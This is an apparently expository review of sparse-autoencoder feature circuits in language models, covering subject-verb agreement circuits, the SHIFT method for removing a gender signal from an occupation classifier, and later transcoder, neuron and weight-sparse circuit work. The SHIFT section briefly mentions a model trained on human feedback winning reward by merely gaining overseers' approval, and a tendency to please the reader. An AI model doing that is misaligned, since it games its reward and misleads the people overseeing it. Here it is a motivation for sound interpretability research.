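| Random sample | 52.8 | 32.6 |
| Agreement across a relative clause | 62.3 | 30.2 |
| Occupation from a biography | 81.5 | 36.0 |

Features scored higher than neurons in every row. Features that matter for a task also scored higher than random features, while relevance to the task made little difference for neurons. This is encouraging for the method, because the features that end up in circuits are the ones people have to interpret.

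Marks and colleagues recruited the raters from the Slack channel of ARENA, a training programme in AI safety, and describe them as machine learning researchers interested in alignment and safety. They acknowledge that this affected the results and expect a random sample of people to disagree more. People who already work with neural networks may also find it easier to see a pattern in a feature's activity, or be quicker to believe there is one.

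I would worry more about what the score measures when judging whether the labels are right. Raters scored how interpretable a unit seemed, and the procedure didn't check whether their descriptions predict when the unit is active. Marks and colleagues noticed that raters tended to describe features by topic, for example "text about politics", and to overlook grammatical patterns such as plural nouns. A rater could make that mistake and still give the feature a score of 90. This is a weakness for studying agreement, because the important features there are grammatical.

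### Agreement across a relative clause

Marks and colleagues look most closely at the circuit that handles sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees have". Its 86 nodes are 69 features, which they labelled themselves, and 17 SAE errors.

Most of the nodes, 48 features and 8 errors, respond to whether the subject is singular or plural. They are spread over the embeddings and the MLPs and residual stream of layers 0 to 4. At "girls", these features detect a plural noun. Marks and colleagues trace two pathways from there to the verb.

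In the first pathway, which is fairly direct, the plural-noun features promote plural verb forms in general through features in the last two layers that favour one verb form or the other. In the second, features in layers 2 and 3 respond to the beginning of a relative clause or prepositional phrase (here, "that"), and other features respond to its end. At "sees", the last word before the missing verb, attention brings in the information that the subject is plural, and the verb-form features make "have" more likely than "has".

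The label "relative clause detector" is incomplete for the features in the middle of this second pathway, because they must also encode whether the subject is singular or plural. With paired prompts, a node scores zero if it has the same value on both. The word "that" follows the subject whether the subject is "girl" or "girls", so a feature that responded only to the start of a relative clause would score zero and be left out of the circuit. The features that were included must therefore be active to different degrees after singular and plural subjects. This fits the account of the pathway, which needs something to carry the number forward.

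The labels on the error nodes are even weaker, because Marks and colleagues can group errors only by their position in the network.

The circuit for agreement across a relative clause shares over 85 per cent of its features with the one for agreement across a prepositional phrase. The model seems to process "that the teacher sees" and "near the cars" as similar interruptions. The circuits for the two structures without an interruption overlap less with it and look simpler, with noun-number features leading straight to verb-form features. Some of this difference may be due to the node threshold, which Marks and colleagues set at 0.2 for those two circuits and 0.1 for the others. Still, the grouping matches that of Finlayson and colleagues, who found that similar structures had more of their important neurons in common in GPT-2.

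Pythia-1B, a larger model in the same family, provides further support. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, picked out 18 of its neurons and one attention head using only sentences with prepositional phrases. Replacing the activations of these components with their averages removed 78 per cent of the model's preference for the right verb in such sentences, and 76 per cent in sentences with a relative clause like the one above. The circuit failed when they appended an adverb, the case that Marks and colleagues did not try.

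Gemma-2-2B has both pathways, as well as features that track the grammatical number of a noun phrase's head noun. These features are active until the end of the phrase, except on any phrase inside it whose noun has the opposite number. They promote the matching verb form, especially at the last word of the phrase. In "The girls that the teacher sees", a plural feature of this kind would be active at "girls" but not at "the teacher".

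### What a faithfulness of 0.21 supports

The 86-node circuit and the 223-node Gemma circuit each have a faithfulness of only 0.21. Marks and colleagues aimed only for a score above 0.2, and the low faithfulness is the tradeoff for a circuit small enough to label by hand.

The figure is lower than the average over four structures, where about 100 nodes recover most of the performance. Agreement across a relative clause is probably one of the harder structures, and faithfulness may also rise steeply as the circuit grows past 86 nodes.

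The score of 0.21 also doesn't mean that the circuit gets the verb right 21 per cent of the time. In the invented example, the full model gives the right verb 33 times the probability of the wrong one, and the fully ablated model gives it 1.6 times. A circuit scoring 0.21 would give it about 3 times. It might well choose correctly on most prompts, but by a much smaller margin than the full model.

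There is good evidence that the model contains features for the subject's number and features for the verb's form, and that these features affect which verb it predicts. The two-pathway account of how they connect is plausible, but it relies on estimated edges that nobody tested by cutting them.

A score of 0.21 does not show that the model mostly does the task this way. The other four-fifths could come from more features of the same kind, such as hundreds of weaker ones that each respond to a few particular plural nouns, in which case the account is correct but incomplete. Or much of it could come from a different mechanism, such as memorised pairings of certain nouns with certain verbs. The score would be 0.21 in either case. Since 17 of the nodes are errors, the interpretable part of the circuit may well account for less than a fifth.

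Larger circuits recover most of the behaviour, but Marks and colleagues did not label them. They have shown that one feature circuit can be readable and a different one can be faithful.

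## Removing gender from an occupation classifier

A circuit that explains only part of a behaviour may still be enough to change it. Marks and colleagues tried this on a classifier that had learned to guess people's occupations largely from their gender. In their method, Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT), a person inspects the features in the classifier's circuit and ablates those they judge irrelevant to the task.

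The usual way to stop a classifier from relying on an unwanted signal is to train it on examples where that signal predicts the wrong answer, such as biographies of male nurses. Marks and colleagues designed SHIFT for cases where no such examples exist. For instance, if every X-ray of a sick patient comes from one hospital and every X-ray of a healthy patient comes from another, the data provides no way to distinguish signs of illness from signs of the hospital. The researchers also had AI training in mind, because a model trained on human feedback may get the same reward for behaving well as for merely getting its overseers' approval.

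### Training data in which gender predicts the label

The biographies come from Bias in Bios, a dataset that Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues published in 2019. The training set contains only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier can get every label right from "he" and "she" alone. The test set has equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

The classifier is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation vector, with weights fitted by logistic regression. Its input is the residual stream of Pythia-70M after the second-to-last layer, averaged over all tokens in the biography. The language model stays fixed.

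Marks and colleagues score the probe's predictions on the balanced set twice, once against each person's profession and once against their gender. Let s be its accuracy at predicting the profession of male professors and female nurses, and d its accuracy for female professors and male nurses. Then

profession accuracy = (s + d)/2

gender accuracy = (s + 1 − d)/2

because for a female professor or a male nurse, a prediction that matches the profession contradicts the gender. Subtracting d from s gives 2 × (gender accuracy) − 1, so the ideal gender accuracy is 50 per cent, where the probe does equally well on both pairs. The original probe scored 61.9 per cent on profession and 87.4 per cent on gender. It was therefore right about 99 per cent of the male professors and female nurses, and about 24 per cent of everyone else.

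### Finding and ablating the gender features

SHIFT starts by computing a feature circuit for the probe's accuracy, with zero as the patch value because biographies have no partner sentence. At a node threshold of 0.1, the circuit contained 67 features.

Next, a person judges whether each feature is relevant to profession. Marks and colleagues used much the same information they had given the people who rated features for interpretability. One attention feature in layer 3 was active on words about women in women's biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely, so they marked it for removal. A residual-stream feature in layer 2 was active on "RN" and "nurse", so they kept it. Many of the others detected gendered pronouns or names. In all, they judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant.

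They then set every occurrence of those 55 features to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the probe on the same biased biographies with the features still set to zero. The probe's original weights were suited to activations that contained gender, so retraining lets it make better use of the remaining information.

The judging used no labels beyond the biased ones. In principle, it also doesn't require knowing the unwanted signal in advance, but the experiment didn't test that because Marks and colleagues had built the dataset themselves and knew that gender was the problem.

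| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |

The last column gives the probe's lowest profession accuracy among the four groups. SHIFT cut the gap between s and d from 75 points to 8, and retraining halved the remaining gap.

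The oracle is a probe trained on the balanced set with the true profession labels, so its accuracy is roughly what a linear probe can achieve on these activations. SHIFT with retraining matched the oracle's overall accuracy and came within three points of its accuracy on the worst group.

Marks and colleagues used concept bottleneck probing, which restricts the probe to relevant concepts, to test whether they could get the same result without an autoencoder. They chose twenty keywords, ten about healthcare and ten about academia, and gave the probe only the similarity between the biography's activation and each keyword's. The probe did fairly well but left a gap of 20 points between s and d, perhaps because the model's vector for "nurse" contains some information about gender.

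The feature skyline replaces human judgement with labels that SHIFT doesn't have. It ablates the 55 features in the circuit that contribute most to predicting gender on the balanced set. It matched SHIFT's profession accuracy, which suggests that the human judgements were good. But its accuracy on the worst group was 13 points lower than SHIFT's, so the skyline isn't an upper limit, despite its name. A feature that helps to predict gender may also help to predict profession, and a person can decide to keep it.

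The neuron skyline does the same with 55 neurons, to test whether features are better units for editing. Marks and colleagues had wanted to run SHIFT itself on neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. The skyline performed poorly, but this may be because 55 neurons were too few. In the agreement experiments, removing a behaviour took hundreds of neurons but only a few nodes from a feature circuit. Features allow a much smaller edit, but a larger set of neurons might also have worked.

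### Would deleting a few words have been enough?

The main objection to the experiment is that the task is too easy. A biography usually reveals gender through individual words such as "she" and "Mr", and the probe averages over every token. An autoencoder whose features only detect particular tokens could therefore succeed.

The embeddings offer a direct test because a feature there can depend only on the token, not on its context. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, compared ablations at different places in Pythia-70M. Their biased probe classified professions with 59 per cent accuracy. Accuracy rose to 88 per cent when they ablated gender features in all the places that Marks and colleagues had, to 86 per cent when they ablated only those in the embeddings, and to 84 per cent when they ablated only those in layers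 0 to 4.

The difference is larger for the worst group. Of the 55 features that Marks and colleagues removed, ten are in the embeddings. Ablating only those ten gives a worst-group accuracy of 72.3 per cent, while ablating only the other 45 gives 58.5 per cent.

Deleting words from the text works as well and needs no autoencoder. With pronouns and gendered titles removed from the biased biographies, a probe on layer 1 of Pythia-70M reaches 93.7 per cent accuracy on profession and 89.2 per cent on the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. On layer 4, where the original probe reads, the figure is 86.5 per cent.

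SHIFT has an advantage over a list of words to delete because a circuit can reveal the problem without anyone suspecting gender first, but here the embedding features would have revealed it just as well. Karvonen and colleagues provide a better defence of SHIFT. They used a TopK autoencoder, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest coefficients, and ablated features only in the residual stream at layer 4. This gave 90 per cent, more than the original method achieved with 16 autoencoders. By layer 4 the model has mixed information between tokens, so token-level features in the embeddings are sufficient for the edit but not necessary. Even so, because deleting words can also solve this task, success on it is little evidence that SHIFT would work on a signal with no tell-tale words, such as a model's tendency to please its reader.

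### SHIFT as a test of autoencoders

Karvonen and colleagues were mainly interested in turning SHIFT into an automatic score for autoencoders. They replaced the human judge with a language model, or skipped the judging and chose features by their effect on a second probe trained to predict the unwanted signal. That effect is once again a slope times a change in activation, and it is cheap to compute because the probe reads the autoencoder's output directly. The score is

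S = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_oracle − A_biased)

where each A is an accuracy on the intended task. By this formula, the original SHIFT edit without retraining scores (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86, and the neuron skyline scores 0.44.

Probes on Gemma-2-2B relied mostly on profession, even when gender predicted the label equally well. Karvonen and colleagues therefore reversed the test on that model, removing profession to improve the classification of gender. This reversed test doesn't remove a bias in the ordinary sense. For professors and nurses, the best edit raised gender accuracy from 64 to 83 per cent and lowered profession accuracy from 86 to 65 per cent.

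*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) made the score part of a standard set of tests, under the name Spurious Correlation Removal, and applied it to more than 200 autoencoders. The test covers four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, where the unwanted signal is whether the review is positive. With a fixed number of features to ablate, most types of autoencoder did worse as their dictionaries grew. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries split one broad feature into several narrow ones. Such splitting would also make a circuit longer to read and make it easier to miss some of the relevant features when editing. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together in nested dictionaries, generally improved with size.

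*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives good reasons to distrust this score. Chanin tested the score on artificial activations built from known features, so that trained autoencoders could be compared with a perfect one. With ten features ablated, the perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 ablated, the rank correlation between the score and how well an autoencoder had recovered the true features was −0.64. A plausible reason is that a perfect autoencoder needs only one feature for the unwanted signal, so ablating others can only do damage. On Gemma-2-2B, the score also fell as some autoencoders were trained, even with ten features ablated.

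Chanin recommends against using the score, although researchers still use it. *Aligned Training* (2026), for instance, relies on it to show that a new training method produces more useful features. The score's flaws don't undermine the original edit, because Marks and colleagues measured the edit's success directly on biographies. But a higher score is weak evidence that a dictionary is better for finding circuits.

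### Features against simpler methods

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have done badly in several comparisons. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge in *SAEBench* that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of its tasks. Chanin reviews further results from 2025 and 2026. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes built on SAE features did worse than plain logistic regression, including when training data were scarce or wrongly labelled. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues found that prompting a model, or adding the difference between two average activations, steered its output better than SAE features did. Most awkwardly, Anton Korznikov and colleagues reported that dictionaries of random features matched trained ones on interpretability scores, probing and causal editing.

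These results don't settle whether SHIFT is worth using, because most of the simpler methods work only if the attribute to remove is known in advance. Logistic regression can find a gender direction only with gender labels, and in this training set those would be identical to the profession labels.

Whitening, which rescales activations so that every direction has the same variance, doesn't need such labels. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that an ordinary probe relies more on directions in which activations vary a lot, and that unwanted signals often lie in those directions. Whitening before training removes this effect. But the paper's formula for an artificial dataset suggests that whitening would work less well on biographies like these. At the noise level in the paper's simulations, if the unwanted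 signal agrees with the label 90 per cent of the time, a probe trained after whitening gives the intended signal about 46 times as much weight as the unwanted one, once both are on the same scale. As the agreement approaches 100 per cent, the two weights become equal, so whitening would stop gender from dominating but wouldn't remove it.

Some editing results are more encouraging. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, ablated SAE features in Gemma-2-9B to reduce demographic stereotypes while preserving the model's ability to recognise demographic groups. This is a harder test than Bias in Bios because deleting the relevant words would also destroy that ability. Ablating features chosen by their causal effect reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions and left the recognition of names intact, but choosing features by correlation worked better for stereotypes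 about education. For models that handle both images and text, *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) revises the usual procedure to use the autoencoder's encoder weights. It reports the best results to date on two face datasets among methods that remove bias without retraining the model.

SAE features look most useful when nobody can name the unwanted signal in advance, since a simpler method will often do as well or better when someone can.

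### What a successful edit is evidence for

Ablating the features reduced gender accuracy from 87.4 to 54.0 per cent, which is strong evidence that they carried the gender signal the probe was using. Retraining the probe strengthens this evidence. Gender still predicted every training label, so the new probe could have used gender again if enough of that signal had remained easy to extract, but gender accuracy fell further, to 52.0 per cent.

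The edit is much weaker evidence about whether the circuit is complete. A faithfulness test ablates everything outside the circuit, while SHIFT ablates most of the circuit's features and leaves everything outside it running. The profession accuracy of 88.5 per cent therefore comes from the 12 remaining features, the SAE errors and whichever of the roughly half a million other features are active. SHIFT would have worked just as well if the circuit had missed most of the features the model uses to recognise nurses, because it would not have ablated them.

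A successful edit doesn't confirm the role of every feature it removes, and the same is true of an edit to a piece of a weight matrix. Removing the ten embedding features alone produces most of the effect. Many of the other 45 may only pass on what those ten detect, and a few may have no meaningful effect on the result.

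## Later circuits built from transcoders, neurons and sparse weights

A sparse feature circuit needs trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) throughout the model, error nodes that nobody can interpret, and edges estimated from slopes. Researchers accepted these drawbacks because circuits made of neurons seemed far larger, and because they were studying ordinary dense models, in which almost every weight is nonzero. Later researchers have questioned each of these conditions, some without using SAEs.

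### Fewer autoencoders in a larger model

Marks and colleagues used three autoencoders per layer, so an 80-layer model such as Llama-70B would need 240. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* points out that the autoencoders usually have more parameters in total than the model itself, and its experiments use four, all on the residual stream. Everything a later layer uses has to pass through this stream, so the features at one depth should cover all the information the rest of the model needs. Features of an attention or MLP output can't do this, because later layers also use information in the stream that didn't come from that output.

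Fewer errors build up with so few autoencoders, so circuits chosen with the learned mask can work without the error nodes that Pythia-70M's circuits needed. One circuit reached 95 per cent faithfulness with fewer than 20 features.

The most informative task was one that smaller models perform poorly on. The prompt contains a Python dictionary of names and ages, followed by a lookup such as age["Maria"], and the model has to predict either the first digit of the age or "Traceback", the word that begins an error message. The circuit relied on features that detect repeated tokens. If the name in the lookup has appeared before, the model predicts a number, and otherwise it predicts an error. Because these features respond to any repetition, the researchers swapped the names and ages, so that looking up "Ethan" should produce an error. The model still assigned a probability of 66 per cent to "1",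 the first digit of Ethan's age, and only 8 per cent to "Traceback".

A successful prediction like this is better evidence than a high faithfulness score because it concerns a kind of input that wasn't used to find the circuit. But the report gives only one such prompt and no failure rate over many dictionaries.

The drawback of using four autoencoders is clearest on the task in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence about Mary and John. The model has to carry a name from the bottom layers to the output, so the circuit needs a feature for that name at all four depths, even if the model doesn't change it in between. The circuits for this task were large and contained many features for individual names.

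### Transcoders and exact edges

An SAE on an MLP's output describes what the MLP produced but not how the MLP computed it. An earlier feature affects these output features through the MLP's neurons, so the slope of the edge between them depends on which neurons are active. Changing the earlier feature can change which neurons are active, and therefore the slope.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, avoid this by using transcoders, sparse networks trained to imitate the MLP. A transcoder reads the MLP's input h and predicts its output. Each of its features t has a direction eₜ that it reads and a direction vₜ that it writes. Its activation is

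aₜ = JumpReLU(eₜ · h)

where JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. The sum of all the aₜvₜ approximates the MLP's output, so the transcoder can take the place of the MLP and its neurons.

The input h is a sum of the starting vectors, the attention outputs and the earlier MLP outputs. Two nonlinear steps remain between features, the calculation of the attention weights and the normalisation. Ameisen and colleagues run the original model on the prompt, record the attention weights and the normalisation divisors, and then hold them fixed. Attention becomes a fixed mixture of linear maps, and normalisation becomes division by a constant. The number that feature t compares with its threshold is then exactly a sum over earlier nodes s:

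eₜ · h = Σₛ aₛ w(s→t)

The edge from s to t is the term aₛ w(s→t). For a direct path through the residual stream, w(s→t) is the dot product of the direction s writes and the direction t reads, divided by the normalisation constant.

Suppose a feature for Texas has a threshold of 1. A Dallas feature contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2, a feature for states contributes 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the error nodes contribute −0.4. The sum is 2.2, which is above the threshold, so the Texas feature's activation is 2.2. Without the Dallas feature, the sum is 0.2, which is below the threshold, so the activation is zero. The edges add up exactly to the feature's input, but the threshold makes its activation a nonlinear function of that input.

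Ameisen and colleagues mostly use cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later layers. This shortens the graphs. For example, when separate transcoders for each layer produce a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, a cross-layer transcoder can replace the chain with features in layer 1. But the original model may do this computation in several steps, in which case the shorter graph is less accurate, though easier to read.

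#### What the error nodes leave unexplained

To match the original model on a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's reconstruction. This difference is a vector with no stated meaning, as SAE errors are, but unlike them it has no incoming edges, so a path traced back from the output stops when it reaches an error node. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the correction works only for the prompt it came from.

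The correction guarantees that the outputs match, so the match is not evidence that the transcoder works like the model. A harder test is to leave out the correction and replace every MLP with the transcoder. In an 18-layer model, the largest transcoder, with 10 million features, produced the same most likely token as the original model on about half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence.

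Another measure, the replacement score, is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes, which represent what the transcoders leave unexplained. In a representative pair of graphs for one prompt, the score was 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for the layer-by-layer version, so error nodes accounted for 39% of the influence even in the better graph.

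The edges are exact only when the model's attention and normalisation are held fixed. In the real model, removing a feature can change where later layers attend. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and they suspect it acts mainly by changing attention patterns, which the graph can't show.

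They also tested the graphs by intervening on the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the frozen model and the original model pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew in later layers, especially in the sizes of the effects. A transcoder graph is therefore a good source of hypotheses about which features affect which, but it doesn't reliably predict how large those effects will be in later layers.

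#### Finding a graph from a single prompt

Marks and colleagues needed a dataset and a measure of the behaviour, whereas the open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) produces a transcoder graph from one prompt, for models of up to 14 billion parameters. The graphs still need pruning. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the default pruning setting left 55 nodes, and a setting that pruned less left 236.

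Hanna and colleagues used the library on Gemma-2-2B with a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained features for Texas, suggesting that the model first identifies the state and then its capital. To test this, they multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set features for California to ten times the value they had on a similar prompt about Oakland. The most likely answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, although such large changes show what the features can do more clearly than how much they normally contribute.

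A graph built from a single prompt describes only how the model handles that prompt. Hanna and colleagues say that combining several graphs into one account of how a model does a task remains an unsolved problem.

### Neurons inside the MLP

Researchers use transcoders and SAEs because they believe that circuits made of neurons are large and unreadable. In 2024, Marks and colleagues needed around 1,500 neurons to recover half of Pythia-70M's performance on subject-verb agreement. But when Arora and colleagues ran the same tests on Llama 3.1 8B, they found that about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

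Most of the difference comes from what they counted as a neuron. Marks and colleagues used the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the second weight matrix. Arora and colleagues used the activations just before that matrix, which come out of the MLP's nonlinear function σ. (Llama multiplies these by a second signal, but the result is still one number per neuron.)

The function σ acts on each of those numbers separately, so individual neurons matter to the network's computation. Arora and colleagues suggest that this encourages the model to align its features with neurons. The output coordinates have no such role. If one neuron encodes that the subject is plural, it adds its activation times one column of W₂ to the output. That column will usually have nonzero entries at all 4,096 coordinates, so a circuit may need thousands of output nodes to represent what one neuron encodes. In the experiments,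 circuits of true MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. The same pattern appeared in two Gemma-2 models.

The rest of the difference comes from the scoring method. With integrated gradients, MLP neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features. This difference disappeared when Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which treats parts of the network as constants when computing scores. When they supplied only the original sentences, without paired sentences that differ in grammatical number, the neurons gave smaller circuits than any alternative, including SAE features.

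The figures of 1,500 and 200 still aren't directly comparable, because they come from different models and from circuits with different boundaries. Arora and colleagues take each circuit's nodes from only one type of location in the model, so a circuit of MLP neurons leaves the attention layers running and doesn't account for what they compute. Their SAE circuits for MLP outputs in the same model are a fairer comparison, and those were about the same size as the neuron circuits.

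Arora and colleagues also scored the edges between the 1,000 most important neurons. Keeping about 100,000 of these edges gave a faithfulness above 80 per cent, and choosing edges by direct effect worked better than choosing them by total effect. This goes further than Marks and colleagues, who tested no edges, but the test is still indirect because it ablates neurons rather than individual connections. A neuron is ablated when it has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges.

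#### Whether the neurons are readable

On the question about Dallas, the method found 257 neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five groups changed the model's top answer as expected, but changing those of the "state" group did not. Changing the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions.

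The neurons in the agreement circuits are harder to interpret. One of the most important neurons at the subject noun has strongly negative activations on English plural subjects such as "they". Its positive activations are less clean, but seem to occur on plural forms of the Spanish and Portuguese verb for "be able to". An automatic description of the positive activations mentions only the Portuguese word "podem", so someone looking for the representation of a plural subject would probably overlook it.

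Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that neurons need better descriptions and a principled method of grouping. Small circuits don't require a dictionary, but a dictionary may make them easier to label.

### Models trained with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train models to have few connections, whereas all the methods above explain a model after training. After every update, they keep the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They start with dense matrices and gradually reduce the number of entries they keep. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

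With so few nonzero weights, each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so the model is less able to spread a concept over many coordinates. The nodes of a circuit are neurons, attention channels (single coordinates inside a head) and the points where these read from or write to the residual stream. The edges are the nonzero weights, so researchers don't have to estimate them with gradients or decide which small weights are interference, where features seem connected only because they overlap. The online post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes this certainty about edges as the big advantage of the approach.

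Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest set of nodes that could reach a loss of 0.15 with all other nodes fixed at their average values. That loss corresponds to a typical probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer. Circuits in the sparse model had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

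The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction. The two neurons and two attention channels involved have only 41 connections to the whole network, including the 9 in the circuit, so it might be possible to understand them without choosing a task first.

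Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and predicts two if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete sparse model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. Like the dictionary error in Gemma 9B, this result confirms a prediction about new inputs.

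Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand and chose ones that looked simple. The circuit that tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string was only partly interpretable.

#### The cost, and the link to dense models

For a given number of parameters, sparser weights make a model worse at predicting text. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. They don't expect weight-sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

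A sparse model is therefore useful mainly if it helps to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with bridges, small maps that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, which made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second task, choosing between a colon and a new line.

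It is unclear how much the circuits of separately trained sparse and dense models have in common. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained both kinds of model on simple logical proofs. Groups of connections overlapped little, sometimes barely more than random groups would. The overlap between attention heads looked high, but it fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke ties between equally scored heads at random. The models could still share an algorithm, but a count of shared parts is not enough evidence to draw conclusions about a dense model from a sparse one.

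#### A small circuit that the model doesn't use

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work on two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, though the advantage was slight on one of three tasks. But the search also found a small circuit for a task the model had no reason to learn, predicting "when" after a sentence about a woman and "is" after one about a man. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95 per cent accuracy, compared with around 10 for choosing "he" or "she".

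Other circuits behaved differently from the model. In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the right next word is "him", which refers to the first person named. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the gender of the second person named. Many of the circuits did this and failed when both people had the same gender, whereas the full model was right 81 per cent of the time. Some nodes also had a different meaning in the circuit than in the model.

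The problem comes from choosing which nodes to remove by how well the remaining ones do the task. With enough nodes to choose from, the search can assemble a new solution instead of finding the one the model already uses. Gao and colleagues' circuits may be less affected, because they replaced removed nodes with averages, while Drori mostly set them to zero. Drori says the results count against this way of finding circuits, not against training with sparse weights. The mask for Gemma 9B selects features in the same general way, but passed a relevant check on subject-verb agreement. In many cases, ablating a random group of 14 features from a 55-feature circuit reduced the circuit's performance and the full model's by similar amounts.

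### When a single weight matters

A circuit describes what a weight does for one task, but the same weight may do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, instead study when a given weight matters across text like the model's training data.

They set one MLP weight to zero and find the positions where the model's predictions change most. A language model looks at these passages and writes up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the current token is import or from". To test a rule, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compare four average losses. L₀ is the loss of the intact model, and L₋ is the loss with the weight removed everywhere. L_in is the loss when the weight is present only where the rule applies, and L_out is the loss when it is present only where the rule doesn't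 apply. Then

recovery = (L₋ − L_in) / (L₋ − L₀)

inverse = (L₋ − L_out) / (L₋ − L₀)

and the score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. Restoring it where the rule applies brings the loss down to 2.3401, and restoring it everywhere else brings it down only to 2.3408. The recovery is 0.9 and the inverse is 0.2, so the score is 0.8. A weight passes if it scores at least 0.75. The rule may apply to at most half of all positions, because a rule that always applied would get a perfect score and explain nothing.

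The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The strictest test, in the last column, requires a reliably high average over ten further samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python model, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Stories model, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Stories model, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

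The two models trained on stories give the fairest comparison because they learned from the same text. The gap between them is less than twofold on the text used to write the rules, but more than sixfold on the strictest test. Many of the dense models' apparent successes were evidently due to chance in the sample. Part of the gap may come from measurement, because individual weights in dense models tend to have very small effects that noise can easily hide. About a quarter of the sparse models' more influential weights passed.

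A weight can be more specific than its neuron. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers in general, but its nine nonzero input weights matter in different cases, some for one-digit numbers and others for two- or three-digit numbers. A rule can also be too simple to describe a weight. One weight in the quotation-mark circuit scored −0.98 with a rule that could use only the current token, and 0.83 with one that could also use the previous eight tokens.

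Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim stress that a rule describes when a weight matters, not what the weight computes. Most nonzero weights in the sparse models and almost all weights in the dense models failed to meet even this limited standard. A single weight is a poor unit of explanation in a dense model, which is a reason to look for other directions in the parameter vector.

### Whether small circuits need SAEs

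For subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits built from MLP neurons were about the same size as circuits built from SAE features, with no autoencoder to train and no SAE errors to account for. Weight-sparse models also suggest that small circuits can be found without SAEs, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary models because their training forced the connections to be few.

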